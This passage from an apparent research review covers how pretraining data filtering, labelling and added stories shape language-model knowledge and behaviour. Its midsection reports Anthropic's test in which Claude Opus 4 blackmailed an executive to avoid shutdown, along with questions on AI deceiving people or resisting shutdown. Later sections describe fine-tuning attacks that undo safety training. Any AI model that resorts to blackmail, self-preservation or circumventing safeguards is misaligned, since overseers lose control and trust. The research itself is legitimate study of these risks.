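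The results of Raza and colleagues suggest that such examples help, since training on false claims with corrections made models better at rejecting new ones. *Beyond Belief* (2026) provides a small warning about training on genuine material alone. A model read a message and decided whether to act on a request based on it, for example by sending a payment. Fine-tuning on genuine requests alone made the model more likely to act. However, both studies fine-tuned finished models, and neither tested the effect of removing myths and their corrections from pretraining text.

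A model that can identify a claim as false does not always correct it. In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 300 false claims, first on their own and then inside routine requests, such as a writing task with instructions to avoid extra commentary.

| Model | Corrected on its own | Corrected inside a task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96.3% | 10.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0% | 13.7% |
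| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.3% | 50.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 68.3% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 98.7% | 79.7% |

The measured drop may be larger than a typical user would experience. The researchers wrote up to ten versions of each request and report how many attempts it took to get a model to go along with the claim, so a model apparently failed if it did so even once. The instruction to avoid commentary also gave the models a reason not to correct the claim. Still, the models had shown they could correct most of these claims.

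Measurements inside Qwen3.5-9B suggest that the model still detected the errors. The false words were about as improbable to it inside a task as on their own (correlation 0.96). Chen and colleagues then steered the model's activations towards those it had when correcting a claim. Without any new training text, it corrected 58.2% of the claims in requests where it had previously corrected none.

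## What happens when fiction is removed

A developer might want to remove novels from a model's training text for fear that the model will repeat invented facts, imitate cruel characters or behave like the hostile machines of science fiction. There is little evidence that removing fiction would prevent invented facts or cruelty, and some evidence that removing books makes a model less capable. Researchers have studied the concern about hostile machines more closely, but the largest improvements in their experiments came from adding text about well-behaved AI.

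### What a model can learn from novels

Fiction makes up a good part of the books that developers use as training data. *Generative AI & Fictionality* (Roland and So, 2026) cites a count by Alex Reisner in *The Atlantic*, which found that about a third of the roughly 170,000 books in the training set of Meta's LLaMA model were fiction.

*The AI Fiction Paradox* (2026) describes what novels offer that many other texts do not. They often show how a character's feelings lead to actions and how other people respond. They follow several people, some of whom are wrong about each other, over hundreds of pages. Many also contain conversations in which people avoid saying what they mean. The author's hunch, which is not backed by measurement, is that the gains from such text are large enough to justify significant risk for developers.

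For example, in a novel, Ruth might say "What a lovely evening" and carry her chair to the other end of the terrace. To predict the next few lines well, a model has to infer that she is angry with someone, and a quarrel six chapters earlier may explain why. An encyclopedia article would report only that the couple separated in 1987.

Roland and So tested the effect of novels on BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in hidden words from the text on both sides. They compared a version trained only on Wikipedia with one also trained on BookCorpus, a collection of about 7,000 novels, many of them romance or fantasy. Researchers had valued BookCorpus partly because it contains whole texts with the sentences in order. The novels mattered most for how the model produced characters, meaning plausible people who do not exist.

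Wikipedia contains hardly any conversation, so this comparison probably exaggerates what a modern model would lose. A web corpus also includes forum posts and interviews, from which a model can learn everyday speech without novels. Forum posts are a poorer substitute for long stories in which a passage depends on something 300 pages earlier.

### Removing books from the Pile

One of Longpre and colleagues' models comes close to testing what happens when fiction is removed, though they did not set out to study fiction. They trained it on the Pile without its books, which made up 6.9% of the text. The books were the longest documents in the collection and had both a lot of profanity and high quality scores. The researchers trained other models with a different source removed from each. The table gives changes relative to the model trained on the whole Pile.

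| Source removed | Share of text | Question answering | Toxic generation | Toxicity identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 6.9% | −2.7 | −6.2 | −1.3 |
| OpenWeb (pages linked from Reddit) | 6.9% | −1.4 | −5.2 | −1.5 |
| Legal text | 9.0% | −0.6 | +0.8 | −0.4 |
| Code and mathematics | 19.1% | −0.1 | +0.6 | +0.2 |
| Common Crawl | 26.9% | −4.8 | −2.1 | −1.9 |

The amount of text removed cannot explain the drop in question answering. Removing the books did about twice as much damage as removing the same amount of OpenWeb, while removing almost three times as much code and mathematics did almost no damage. Only removing Common Crawl, which is four times as large as the books, did more damage.

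The breakdown by subject is less reliable. Scores on questions about books rose by 1.0 when the books were removed. Scores on common-sense questions fell by 6.5, but this is weak evidence that novels teach common sense, because they also fell by 5.9 without PubMed, a collection of biomedical papers, and by 5.8 without code. Longpre and colleagues trained only one model per corpus, so the model trained on the whole Pile may have scored well on those questions by chance.

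The fall of 6.2 in toxic generation is smaller than it looks. It appears to be an average of relative changes on three tests. The toxicity probability fell from 45.4% to 43.5% after harmless prompts and from 88.9% to 87.4% after toxic ones. Most of the 6.2 comes from prompts about gender, race and religion, where the toxic share of continuations fell from 4.6% to 4.0%, a difference within the reported margin of error. A toxicity filter reduces abusive output far more than removing fiction does. None of the three tests would detect a character who is cruel in polite language.

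Removing the books also lowered the model's scores on questions based on Wikipedia by 3.5, which suggests that the invented facts in novels had not badly confused it about the real world. A model can also pick up on style, as Llama 2 did when it tended to favour newspapers over novels in the experiment with conflicting biographies.

However, the Pile's books include history, science and self-help as well as novels. The non-fiction could have supplied the useful facts while the novels did some harm.

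### Separating novels from non-fiction

A cleaner test comes from Norway, where the government wanted evidence for a scheme to compensate authors. For *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (2024), de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion weights on 40 billion words that excluded books and newspapers under publishers' control. They then trained copies of it for another 10,000 steps on different selections of the excluded text. One copy was trained on 117,319 works of fiction and another on 359,979 works of non-fiction. Many books had no genre label, so the team sorted those with a classifier that was 98% accurate.

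The researchers tested the models on 28 tasks and found that books and newspapers tended to help, while fiction "seems to be detrimental". If that holds for English, the model trained without books probably did worse at question answering mostly because it lacked their non-fiction.

This result has two limitations. The fiction came to 5.3 billion words and the non-fiction to 12.4 billion, but both copies trained for the same number of steps. The fiction copy therefore trained on each book more than twice as often, and further repetition becomes less useful. The original corpus also already contained out-of-copyright books, presumably including older novels, so the test measures the benefit of adding fiction rather than the harm of having none.

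The tasks also favour non-fiction. They cover factual knowledge, translation, summarising, reading comprehension and similar skills. None requires the model to continue a conversation or write a story, where we would expect novels to help most. A developer building a homework assistant could reasonably leave out novels based on the Norwegian result, but that result is little guide for someone building a writing tool.

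### A blocklist for hostile machines

A developer worried about stories of hostile machines does not need to remove all novels, since most contain no such machines. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tried a narrower filter in *Alignment Pretraining*. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of midtraining, and varied only the text about AI.

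The blocklist has 685 terms. Some trigger removal on their own: the names of 32 misbehaving machines from science fiction (such as Skynet), 29 AI safety organisations and nine AI companies, plus 151 general terms such as "large language model". The rest work in pairs, so the filter removes a document if it contains both a word for an intelligent entity, such as "robot", and a negative word, such as "kills" or "dangerous". It would therefore also remove a robot lawnmower manual that warns of dangerous blades.

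The team accepted such mistakes to catch nearly all the relevant text. It had labelled 230 documents that show AI or other non-human intelligences in conflict with people, and aimed to catch every one while removing less than 10% of the corpus. The final list flagged 9.30% of the pretraining text and 7.88% of the midtraining text. The team repeated other documents to make up for the removed text, so the filtered model still trained on the same number of tokens.

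The team measured behaviour with 4,174 questions that each describe a situation and offer two actions. One action would suit an AI that wanted to gain power, deceive people or avoid being shut down. In one question, an AI is designing its successor and can either make the successor share the developers' goals or secretly give it the AI's own goals. The misalignment rate is the share of questions on which the model picks the action its developers would not want.

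Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions, 2,671 of them from articles and podcasts about AI safety and 1,503 from textbook chapters. For each article question, the team had language models write about 2,800 documents in which an AI in a similar situation behaves badly, and about as many in which it behaves well. Both sets include research papers, news stories, passages of science fiction and film plots. The team added the documents showing bad behaviour to the unfiltered text for one model and those showing good behaviour for another, at about 1% of all tokens. It had no documents written for the textbook questions, so these test whether any effect carries over to new situations.

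The team ran the post-trained models with several different instructions, and these misalignment rates are for the version that did not describe the assistant.

| Training text | Base model: article questions | Base model: textbook questions | After post-training: article questions | After post-training: textbook questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 35% | 29% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 31% | 25% |
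| Bad examples added throughout | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Bad examples added at the very end | 74% | 68% | 46% | 39% |
| Good examples added throughout | 9% | 6% | 13% | 10% |
| Filtered, with good examples added throughout | 4% | 4% | 16% | 13% |

Filtering made the base model choose the bad action less often on both sets of questions. After post-training, the average score on seven tests of general ability was only slightly lower with the filter (0.48) than without it (0.49). Adding good examples worked much better than filtering. Combining the two lowered the base model's rate of bad choices a little further, but this extra benefit disappeared after post-training.

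A rate of 45% is also close to what guessing would produce. A model that always chose the first answer would score 50%, because the team presented the answers in both orders and averaged the results. The unfiltered model had the strongest bias towards choosing an answer for its position, so part of the gap between 45% and 31% may come from this bias and not from a preference for bad actions.

In a personality test, the filtered base model scored higher than the unfiltered one on Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy, which is another reason for caution. Tice and colleagues suspect that its answers were closer to random because it had learned little about how an AI system should behave. Their filter removes friendly and neutral descriptions of AI along with hostile ones, so the model has few examples to draw on when a prompt describes it as an AI.

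### What remained after post-training

All the models then went through the same post-training, with about 2.15 million example conversations followed by preference tuning. The gap between the unfiltered and filtered models on article questions shrank from 14 percentage points to 4. With the instruction "You are an AI assistant", the gap was 10 points (41% against 31%). The model with good examples still did much better in both cases, although its rate rose slightly from 9%. Tice and colleagues think this happened because the safety part of the post-training covered misuse and toxic requests but not deception or seizing power.

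The bad examples had a less predictable effect. After post-training, the model trained on them throughout was less misaligned than the filtered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may have made the bad behaviour easier to target later, as in the Harvard experiment with 4chan posts. But when the team added the bad examples only in the last billion tokens before post-training, where they made up half the text, the misalignment rate was still 46% after post-training.

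Text about badly behaved AI can therefore make a model choose badly, at least when there is a lot of it at the end of training. Ordinary web text about AI is more thinly spread and much more varied. The experiment also used only one model per condition, and it tested choices between two written answers, which is very different from carrying out a plan.

In a side experiment on fiction, the team started from filtered text and added stories during midtraining in place of its usual good examples. One set had 5,219 texts, averaging about 169,000 tokens each, in which a language model had added a loyal AI companion to out-of-copyright fiction such as *Huckleberry Finn*. The other had 28,872 shorter stories about a virtuous entity identified only by a special marker. Both sets did much worse than the usual documents, although prompting the model to act as the virtuous entity brought its rate below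 the unfiltered model's.

Tice and colleagues offer several explanations. The usual documents closely resembled the test questions, while the stories were mostly plot and scenery. A model this small may also be unable to generalise from how Huck Finn's AI companion behaves to how it should design its own successor.

### Anthropic's well-behaved characters

Stories worked better in experiments at Anthropic, which develops Claude. In 2025, its researchers gave Claude Opus 4 control of the email system at a fictional company called Summit Bridge. The emails showed that an executive, Kyle Johnson, was about to shut the model down and was having an affair. The Indian Express reports that the model used blackmail in up to 96% of scenarios that threatened its goals or existence.

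In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations for the model's conduct. Anthropic's training for helpfulness and harmlessness might have accidentally rewarded it. Training for other skills might have had bad side effects. Or the safety training might not have covered this kind of situation, so the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how an AI would act.

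They think the gap in safety training is largely responsible for the blackmail. Nearly all of that training consisted of ordinary chats, while the blackmail scenario gave the model tools and left it to act alone. When they ran reinforcement learning on a smaller Claude model, its behaviour improved even without special preparation, so they concluded that the rewards were not the source. However, that run used only tasks meant to teach harmlessness, so it is evidence against safety training having rewarded blackmail, but not much evidence about side effects from training in coding or other skills.

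Another test changed the AI's name. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 still misbehaved quite often when the prompt called the AI Claude, but less often than when the prompt used other, randomly chosen names. Kutasov and colleagues infer that safety training had linked good conduct with the character called Claude, and that under another name the model relied more on its general expectations of AI. The test does not show where those expectations came from.

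If pretraining had led the model to associate AI characters with bad behaviour, new text might weaken that association. The team generated openly fictional stories about an AI that follows Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of the values and character it wants Claude to have. They did not design the stories to target blackmail or similar tests. They trained a base model on 14 million tokens of these stories, about as much text as a hundred novels, and then on ordinary chat transcripts. This model misbehaved significantly less often than one trained only on the chat transcripts.

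The researchers got better results by combining stories with documents that discuss the constitution. A large set of both reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate comparison, they added about 12,000 stories in which the AI shows good "mental health", for instance by setting boundaries or staying calm. Many of these stories were only about a difficult conversation with a user. Adding them lowered rates of blackmail and other misbehaviour by a further factor of 1.3 to 3.

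The contrast with Tice and colleagues probably has several causes. Anthropic used larger models, and its stories describe the character's reasons and feelings as well as its actions. The stories also focus on the AI's conduct, while the companion in *Huckleberry Finn* is one character among many. Kutasov and colleagues do not know which feature matters, and they say that any stories about kind and ethical AI might be enough. Training on an equal number of good stories about people would show whether the characters need to be AIs.

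### Did science fiction cause the blackmail?

In May 2026, news outlets presented this work as a discovery about science fiction. The Next Web wrote in *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) that Anthropic had traced the behaviour to the science fiction in Claude's training text. Ars Technica ran the headline *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026).

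Anthropic's own claims were weaker or broader. Kutasov and colleagues write that the model "most likely" learned its expectations from science fiction. In a post on X quoted by The Indian Express and Ars Technica, Anthropic blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". Such text could include news reports, forum arguments and essays by AI safety researchers, as well as novels.

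The idea has a sensible mechanism. Finn (2026), in *Better Bedtime Stories for AI*, points out that language models recognise genre well, and that the best-known AI characters, from *The Terminator* to *2001*, are mostly dangerous. The Summit Bridge emails, with their secret affair and approaching deadline, read like the opening of a thriller, and a model that takes them for one may continue in the same genre. Finn compares training models on such stories to raising toddlers on tales of terrible decisions, and argues that developers should add stories in which robots behave well, as well as pruning harmful text.

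Tice and colleagues showed that training a model on descriptions of badly behaved AI can cause it to make bad choices, and some of the documents they added to the training data were science fiction. Kutasov and colleagues showed that training on stories can improve a model's behaviour in situations the stories never mention.

Anthropic added good stories but did not remove any bad ones. A remedy can work without correcting the original cause, so this result does not show that bad stories caused the misbehaviour. In the same research, training on 3 million tokens of conversations in which a user asks for advice on an ethical dilemma cut average misbehaviour in three scenarios from 22% to about 1%. That does not mean Claude had resorted to blackmail because its training data contained too few such conversations.

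Most of the text that Tice and colleagues removed was not fiction. Their filter caught mainly technical documents, articles and essays about science, software, biology, and military or government matters. The most frequent matches were mostly technical terms such as "machine learning", "transformers" and "neural networks". The removed documents they print include a local news report on a public meeting about military AI and a podcast transcript with an advertisement for a networking course. The rule about pairs of words would also have removed stories about killer robots. We can't tell whether the lower misalignment rate came from removing those stories, the essays on AI risk, or something else in the missing 9.3%.

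The model might also have learned blackmail from text about people. Crime novels and court reports often describe it, and a model trained on them can apply the idea to an AI. In one example that Kutasov and colleagues print, the model's reasoning starts from its assigned goal of serving American interests, observes that a shutdown would end its ability to do so, and concludes that the affair is the most effective leverage. This is ordinary reasoning from a goal to a means. According to The Indian Express, the researchers had also told Opus 4 to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals, which encourages the same kind of reasoning.

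A member of Anthropic's alignment team told the journalist Gideon Lewis-Kraus that the point of the blackmail exercise was to have "something to describe to policymakers", with results vivid enough to make the risk feel real (quoted in Willison, 2026). People who consider the scenario staged can cite this remark, and it is a fair reason not to read 96% as a forecast of how often Claude would blackmail someone in an office.

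The objection that the scenario is contrived carries less weight against Anthropic's explanation, which also relies on the scenario seeming like fiction. If a contrived plot leads a model to act out a drama, the model's expectations about AI characters matter. A company that lets a model run its email still has reason to worry, because real offices also have affairs and firings, and the model may mistake those for a story too.

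Testing the popular claim would require at least three versions of one corpus: one missing only stories about hostile machines, one missing only non-fiction about dangerous AI, and one missing an equal amount of unrelated text. A developer would give the resulting models identical post-training, then test each on the blackmail scenario under several names. If science fiction is the main cause, the model trained without the stories should blackmail least. Tice and colleagues put the cost of training each of their models at about $35,000, but those models were too small for realistic tests with tools, so this experiment would need larger and much more expensive ones.

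## Removing knowledge compared with removing habits, and the effect of scale

Filtering has succeeded most clearly at removing specialist knowledge. Researchers have trained models that know very little about a chosen subject, do about as well as usual on others, and are slow to learn the missing subject later. No filter for abuse or falsehood has worked nearly as well. Other researchers have found that very large models may learn most from unfiltered web text. These findings are compatible because the two groups measured different things.

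### Filtering out knowledge of biological threats

*Deep Ignorance* describes an attempt by EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK AI Security Institute to make models safer to release with public weights. Anyone can fine-tune these models, so refusals taught in post-training are easy to undo. The team instead tried to keep the models from ever learning biology that might help someone build a weapon. It measured dangerous knowledge indirectly with WMDP-Bio, a public test of harmless facts from neighbouring topics. One question is which viral vector transfers genes efficiently into both dividing and non-dividing cells.

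The filter had two stages. The first was a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms that a language model had extracted from papers on the topics in the test. About 92% of pretraining documents contained too few of these terms to be flagged and stayed in the corpus. A small classifier then checked the rest. On a labelled test set that included web pages, the blocklist caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. The classifier was meant to keep the others in the corpus. Building and running both stages took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

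The team then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens. The strong filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the blocklist flagged, 8.4% of documents in pretraining and 9.4% in midtraining. The weak filter used the classifier only in midtraining, where it removed 5.0% of documents.

Models can do well on multiple-choice tests without knowing the subject. Always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, so the team dropped the 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly without seeing the question. The team also ran a version that never shows the model the options and instead compares the probabilities the model gives to each full answer. Guessing scores 25% on both versions.

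| Model | Multiple choice | Options hidden | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.0% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

When the answer options were hidden, the filtered models did little or no better than guessing. On multiple choice they kept about half of the unfiltered model's lead over guessing, either because some knowledge got through the filter or because they could still rule out implausible options. The weakly filtered model's higher general average comes almost entirely from one reading test, so it is not good evidence that filtering improves a model. The unfiltered model did not know much biology either, which limits how much the filter could remove.

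### How long the ignorance lasted

Before any tampering, a post-training method called circuit breaking suppressed the biology knowledge about as well as filtering did. Circuit breaking trains a finished model so that harmful text no longer produces its usual activations. The team then fine-tuned the models on papers about the missing topics for 10,000 steps, or about 300 million tokens. Earlier safeguards had typically failed within a few hundred steps of such training. The filtered models resisted relearning the material better than those with circuit breaking.

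Further training on Wikipedia articles also quickly undid circuit breaking, while the filtered models' biology scores did not change. A company that adapts an open model to its own documents could therefore disable circuit breaking by accident, but it would be unlikely to teach the model what was filtered out of its training data.

The team admits that 10,000 steps is not a large obstacle in absolute terms, since its own attacks took about 17 hours on two chips. It thinks a lack of good training text may hold attackers back more than a lack of computing power, because the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make.

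The filtered models could still use biology they had not learned if the prompt supplied it. The team had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no model withstood fine-tuning and a supplied abstract together. A filter therefore offers little protection if a chatbot can search the web for the missing facts, although the user could then look them up too.

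The team also tried teaching the models false biology. It had Claude rewrite the papers with wrong names and numbers, and added the results to midtraining. This was not convincingly better than filtering alone, and often raised the filtered models' test scores. The team suspects the false papers made the models familiar enough with the vocabulary to exploit weaknesses in the test.

### Removing words instead of documents

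Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of neighbouring subjects such as biology. They chose medicine because their models were too small for a meaningful test of dangerous skills but large enough to learn some medicine.

A document filter has to keep or drop a whole page. One page in their data is about growing vegetables in water, but it mentions *E. coli* and salmonella. A token filter can drop those few words and keep the rest. The training loss becomes

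L = − Σₜ mₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

This is the ordinary pretraining loss with one addition, mₜ, which is 0 for tokens that a classifier labels as medical and 1 for all others. The model isn't trained to predict medical tokens, but they remain in its context when it predicts later ones. A stricter version, which Rathi and Radford call removal, also replaces each medical token with a placeholder.

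The researchers labelled words in context using a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into thousands of more interpretable features. They marked a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one. A small classifier learned to reproduce these labels with an error rate of 11%.

The study's largest model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text after token removal only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both kinds of filter had a greater effect on larger models.

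The 7,000-fold figure is less certain than it sounds because it seems to require extending the trend beyond the models Rathi and Radford measured. They increased the training text roughly in proportion to model size, so computation grew with the square of the size. A 7,000-fold reduction in computation therefore corresponds to a model about 84 times smaller, with some 21 million weights. The smallest model in their series had 61 million. The 30-fold figure corresponds to about 330 million weights, well within the range they measured.

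Filtering also had a large effect on question answering. After either kind of filtering, the 1.8-billion-weight models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Token filtering slightly lowered scores on biology and left other subjects unchanged. It also reduced the correctness of answers to common health questions by a factor of at least 10, as graded by a model, with one reply stating that "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

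Rathi and Radford then fine-tuned the models on medical text until they matched the unfiltered model. This took 13 times as many tokens after token removal as after RMU, a method that tries to erase a subject from a finished model. After document filtering it took 1.5 times as many. Randomly flipping even a small share of the labels made the filter much less effective. A lower threshold can make up for a poor classifier by removing more text, if the model is large enough to learn what it needs from the rest.

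### Why a fact may be easier to remove than a habit

*Deep Ignorance* suggests that filtering may work better against knowledge than against tendencies. One possible reason is that specialist knowledge appears in few documents. The name of a viral protein appears mostly in papers about viruses, whereas people are rude in novels, forum threads, court records and film reviews. In *Deep Ignorance*, removing less than a tenth of the documents was enough to bring biology scores down to chance in the stricter test. Welbl and colleagues removed more than three-quarters of C4, and their model still often answered toxic prompts with abuse.

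No study here isolates the effect of concentration, for example by filtering two equally specialised subjects, one found in a few thousand papers and the other scattered across the web. The medical results suggest that even specialist knowledge can be scattered. Document filtering left far more medical knowledge in the model than token filtering did, presumably because much of that knowledge comes from passing mentions in pages about other subjects.

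A model also cannot work out an arbitrary fact, such as the name of a bacterial protein, from text about football or tax law. The filtered biology models are direct evidence of this, since they were trained on half a trillion tokens of other text and still scored at or near chance with the options hidden. Insults, however, can be made from ordinary words, as in "I've met more interesting chairs", which contains no word that a filter would remove.

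Image generators are a useful comparison for habits. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained one on 7.85 million images after removing every image that a safety classifier had flagged. They gave it 10,000 prompts, nine-tenths of them meant to elicit unsafe images, and 16.6% of its output was unsafe. Leaving the flagged images in, at 1.2% of the data, raised this only to 20.6%. When they removed every image that any of four classifiers flagged, the rate was still 13.6%. They think the generator combines things it has learned from safe images into unsafe ones.

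Some of the unsafe output may come from the separate, ready-made model that the generator used to interpret prompts. Replacing it with a safety-trained model lowered the rate of unsafe output from 16.6% to 9.6%. Nudity and sexual content in the output depended strongly on the training images, while hate and self-harm showed no clear link to them. This fits the idea that filtering works best on content a model can depict only if it was trained on examples of it.

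Another possible difference is that later training rarely supplies a missing fact by accident, but may bring back a habit. Training on Wikipedia did not supply the missing biology knowledge. But when Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned their cleanest generator on images that all four classifiers considered safe, its unsafe output rose from 16.6% to 25.3%. They suggest that the new images simply made the generator more capable and realistic, so the increase may not be due to a suppressed habit returning.

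*Deep Ignorance* also includes a more direct test with language models. The team took two chat models, each with 1.7 billion weights, from another research group. That group had filtered toxic and harmful text from one model's pretraining data. The team fine-tuned both models on 3,900 harmful requests with compliant answers. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant, and it was more likely to comply when prompts opened with examples of compliance. This supports the distinction between facts and habits, but the models, filters and attacks all differed from those in the biology experiment. A fair comparison would remove a subject from one copy of a corpus and a habit from another, then put the models trained on each copy through the same later training.

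### Recognising what is missing

Filtering abuse makes a model worse at recognising abuse, but Rathi and Radford found that filtering out medical knowledge does not always make a model worse at refusing medical questions. They fine-tuned their models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones, and the result depended on how the filter worked. After token removal, the model refused health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary questions. After document filtering, the model refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

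Their explanation is that a model with no medical training only has to detect that the words are unfamiliar. A model pretrained without abuse cannot do this, because the words of a cruel sentence also appear in the harmless text it was trained on. Another result fits this explanation: the filtered models could tell medical tokens from others almost as well as the unfiltered one, but they were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease, where detecting unfamiliar words does not help because both subjects are unfamiliar.

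Many targets of filtering are part knowledge and part habit. A slur is a piece of vocabulary, and a particular conspiracy theory is a set of names and claims. A thorough filter might keep a model from ever producing either, but the model would then struggle to recognise them when a user brings them up. The model could also still express contempt for a group of people without using slurs or conspiracy theories.

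Filtering can also shift some tendencies. Tice and colleagues found this when they removed text about AI, though much of the effect faded after post-training. Rathi and Radford expect their results to extend to filtering stories about misaligned AI, but they did not test this. Their view is more optimistic than the one in *Deep Ignorance*.

### When the best filter is no filter

The experiments on biology and medicine removed text to make a model worse at something, whereas most developers filter text to make a model better. Mohri and colleagues found that this benefit disappears with enough computation. They applied five filters to a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl.

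| Filter | What it keeps | Tokens left |
|---|---|---|
| English | Documents that a classifier scores as English | 28.2% |
| Repetition | Documents without too much repeated text | 45.3% |
| Stop words | Documents with at least two common words such as "the" | 50.4% |
| RefinedWeb | Documents that pass these and similar rules | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | RefinedWeb without duplicates or low-quality pages | 2.1% |

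For each version, they looked for the lowest loss that any model could reach:

L*(D) = min over M and N of loss(D, M, N)

D is the dataset, M the number of weights and N the number of training steps. The loss is an average over three collections of relatively clean text, so it measures how well the model predicts the kind of writing developers want.

With 15 million weights, the model trained on raw text never caught up with the models trained on text from the four looser filters. With 330 million or more, models trained on raw text did better than those trained on text from any of the five filters after enough passes over the data. The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, but raw text still gave better results when the researchers increased that to 100 million.

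They then added two kinds of junk on purpose, random strings of letters and extra web pages with the words in random order. Neither did much lasting harm to large models. Among models with 330 million weights, most of those trained with shuffled pages eventually did better than the one trained on the original sample alone. A shuffled page about France still contains "Paris" near "France", so a model can learn something from it.

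### The crossing point

The larger the corpus, the more passes a model needs before raw text gives better results than filtered text. For raw text to beat RefinedWeb, a model with 1 billion weights needed about one pass over the 670-million-token sample, three over 2 billion tokens, and ten over 10 billion. Larger models needed fewer passes. Mohri and colleagues extended these trends to a Common Crawl collection of 240 trillion tokens and estimated that raw text would overtake filtered text at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. They put the largest current pretraining runs near 5 × 10²⁶, about 2,000 times less, and cite a forecast of 10²⁹ by 2030.

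The projection extends far beyond the data, since the full collection is 24,000 times as large as the biggest sample the researchers tested. They made one estimate assuming 600 training tokens per weight and another assuming four passes over the text. The two estimates agree on the amount of computation, but at exactly 10³⁰ operations the first implies a model with about 17 trillion weights and 42 passes over the text, while the second implies one with about 170 trillion weights. Filtering should still improve prediction for any model that developers are likely to train soon.

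Mohri and colleagues explain the pattern with a simple linear model. Suppose the data comes from several tasks, such as predicting news articles and predicting junk, and that the inputs show which task each example belongs to. A model of rank r can represent r independent patterns. Its lowest possible error is

σ²ᵣ₊₁ + σ²ᵣ₊₂ + … + noise

where the σ values measure how much each pattern contributes, from largest to smallest. In the simplest case, each task supplies one pattern. Suppose two useful tasks have values of 3 and 2, and junk has a value of 4. A rank-2 model fits the junk and the first useful task, which leaves an error of 2² = 4 on the other useful task. Removing the junk frees up room for both useful tasks. A rank-3 model has room for all three from the start, so the filter gains it nothing.

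The argument fails when the model can't tell good text from bad, as with a plausible false claim, though the researchers' keyword study suggests such text is rare on the subjects they checked. They saw a milder version of this problem in their experiment, where training on shuffled pages gave no advantage in predicting a document's first word because the model couldn't yet tell whether the document was shuffled.

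### What each result means for manners

The two lines of research are compatible. *Deep Ignorance*, like Rathi and Radford, measured how well a model does on the subject that was removed, while Mohri and colleagues measured how well it predicts text that everyone wants to keep. A large model trained on raw Common Crawl could have the lowest loss on educational writing and also know a great deal about viruses. The case for filtering then depends on whether that knowledge is dangerous enough to justify losing some useful text.

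Rathi and Radford found that filtering out knowledge became more effective as models grew to 1.8 billion weights, but they warn that the trend could reverse in larger models. A very capable model might learn a subject from the few passages that a filter misses, or from examples in the prompt.

None of these language experiments measured whether a model is polite. Mohri and colleagues did no post-training and did not score their models' writing for abuse. Their explanation for why junk does no harm is also a reason for caution. If a large model keeps abusive text apart from other text, it can predict an encyclopedia article well and still continue an insult with another insult, because pretraining rewards accurate prediction of both kinds of text.

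It is still unclear how a filter's effect on habits changes as language models grow. In the image experiments, Friedrich and colleagues tripled the size of the generator and found almost no change in the rate of unsafe output, which went from 16.6% to 16.3% with filtered data and from 20.6% to 19.7% with unfiltered data.

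## Labelling, rewriting and adding text instead of removing it

Filtering out abuse makes a model worse at recognising it, and models still produce some abuse after strict filtering. Developers can instead keep the unwanted text and change what the model learns from it by labelling, penalising, rewriting or commenting on it. In small models, several of these methods have reduced toxic output more than filtering did. Many of these methods work well only if the developer also controls how people use the finished model.

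### Conditional training step by step

In conditional training, a model learns from each passage together with a label. Korbak and colleagues used a classifier to score every sentence for toxicity. They put a "good" marker before sentences that scored below a cut-off and a "bad" marker before the rest, then trained the model on all the text with the ordinary loss. To generate text, they prompted the model with the "good" marker and blocked it from producing either marker. They left a random 1% of sentences unmarked, which slightly improved the model's general ability.

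Suppose the 30 rude sentences in the earlier "shut the" example carry the "bad" marker and the other 70 carry "good". After "good", the best prediction is then the same as if the developer had removed the rude sentences, with a probability of 0 for "hell". After "bad", the probability of "hell" is 1. Without a marker, the model has to average over both cases:

p(text) = p(good) × p(text | good) + p(bad) × p(text | bad)

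For "hell", this is 0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.3, the same as after ordinary training. The labels therefore don't make this model less likely to produce "hell" unless someone uses the "good" marker.

Labelling and filtering differ most when the classifier is wrong. If the classifier wrongly flags the ten "window" sentences, a filter deletes them. A model trained with labels will also avoid "shut the window" after the "good" marker, but it has still learned the phrase and can understand a user who writes it. If the classifier misses an insult, both methods treat it as good text.

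Labelling individual sentences could also preserve calm answers to rude messages, which document filters tend to delete. The rude message is labelled "bad" and the calm answer "good", so the model learns how good text can follow bad. Korbak and colleagues did not make full use of this in their adversarial tests, because they put the "good" marker before the hostile prompt instead of between the prompt and the reply. This may have made the method look weaker than it is.

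### Changing how much a passage counts

Most of the other methods in the same study change the weight of each passage in the loss. With a weight wᵢ for passage xᵢ, the loss is

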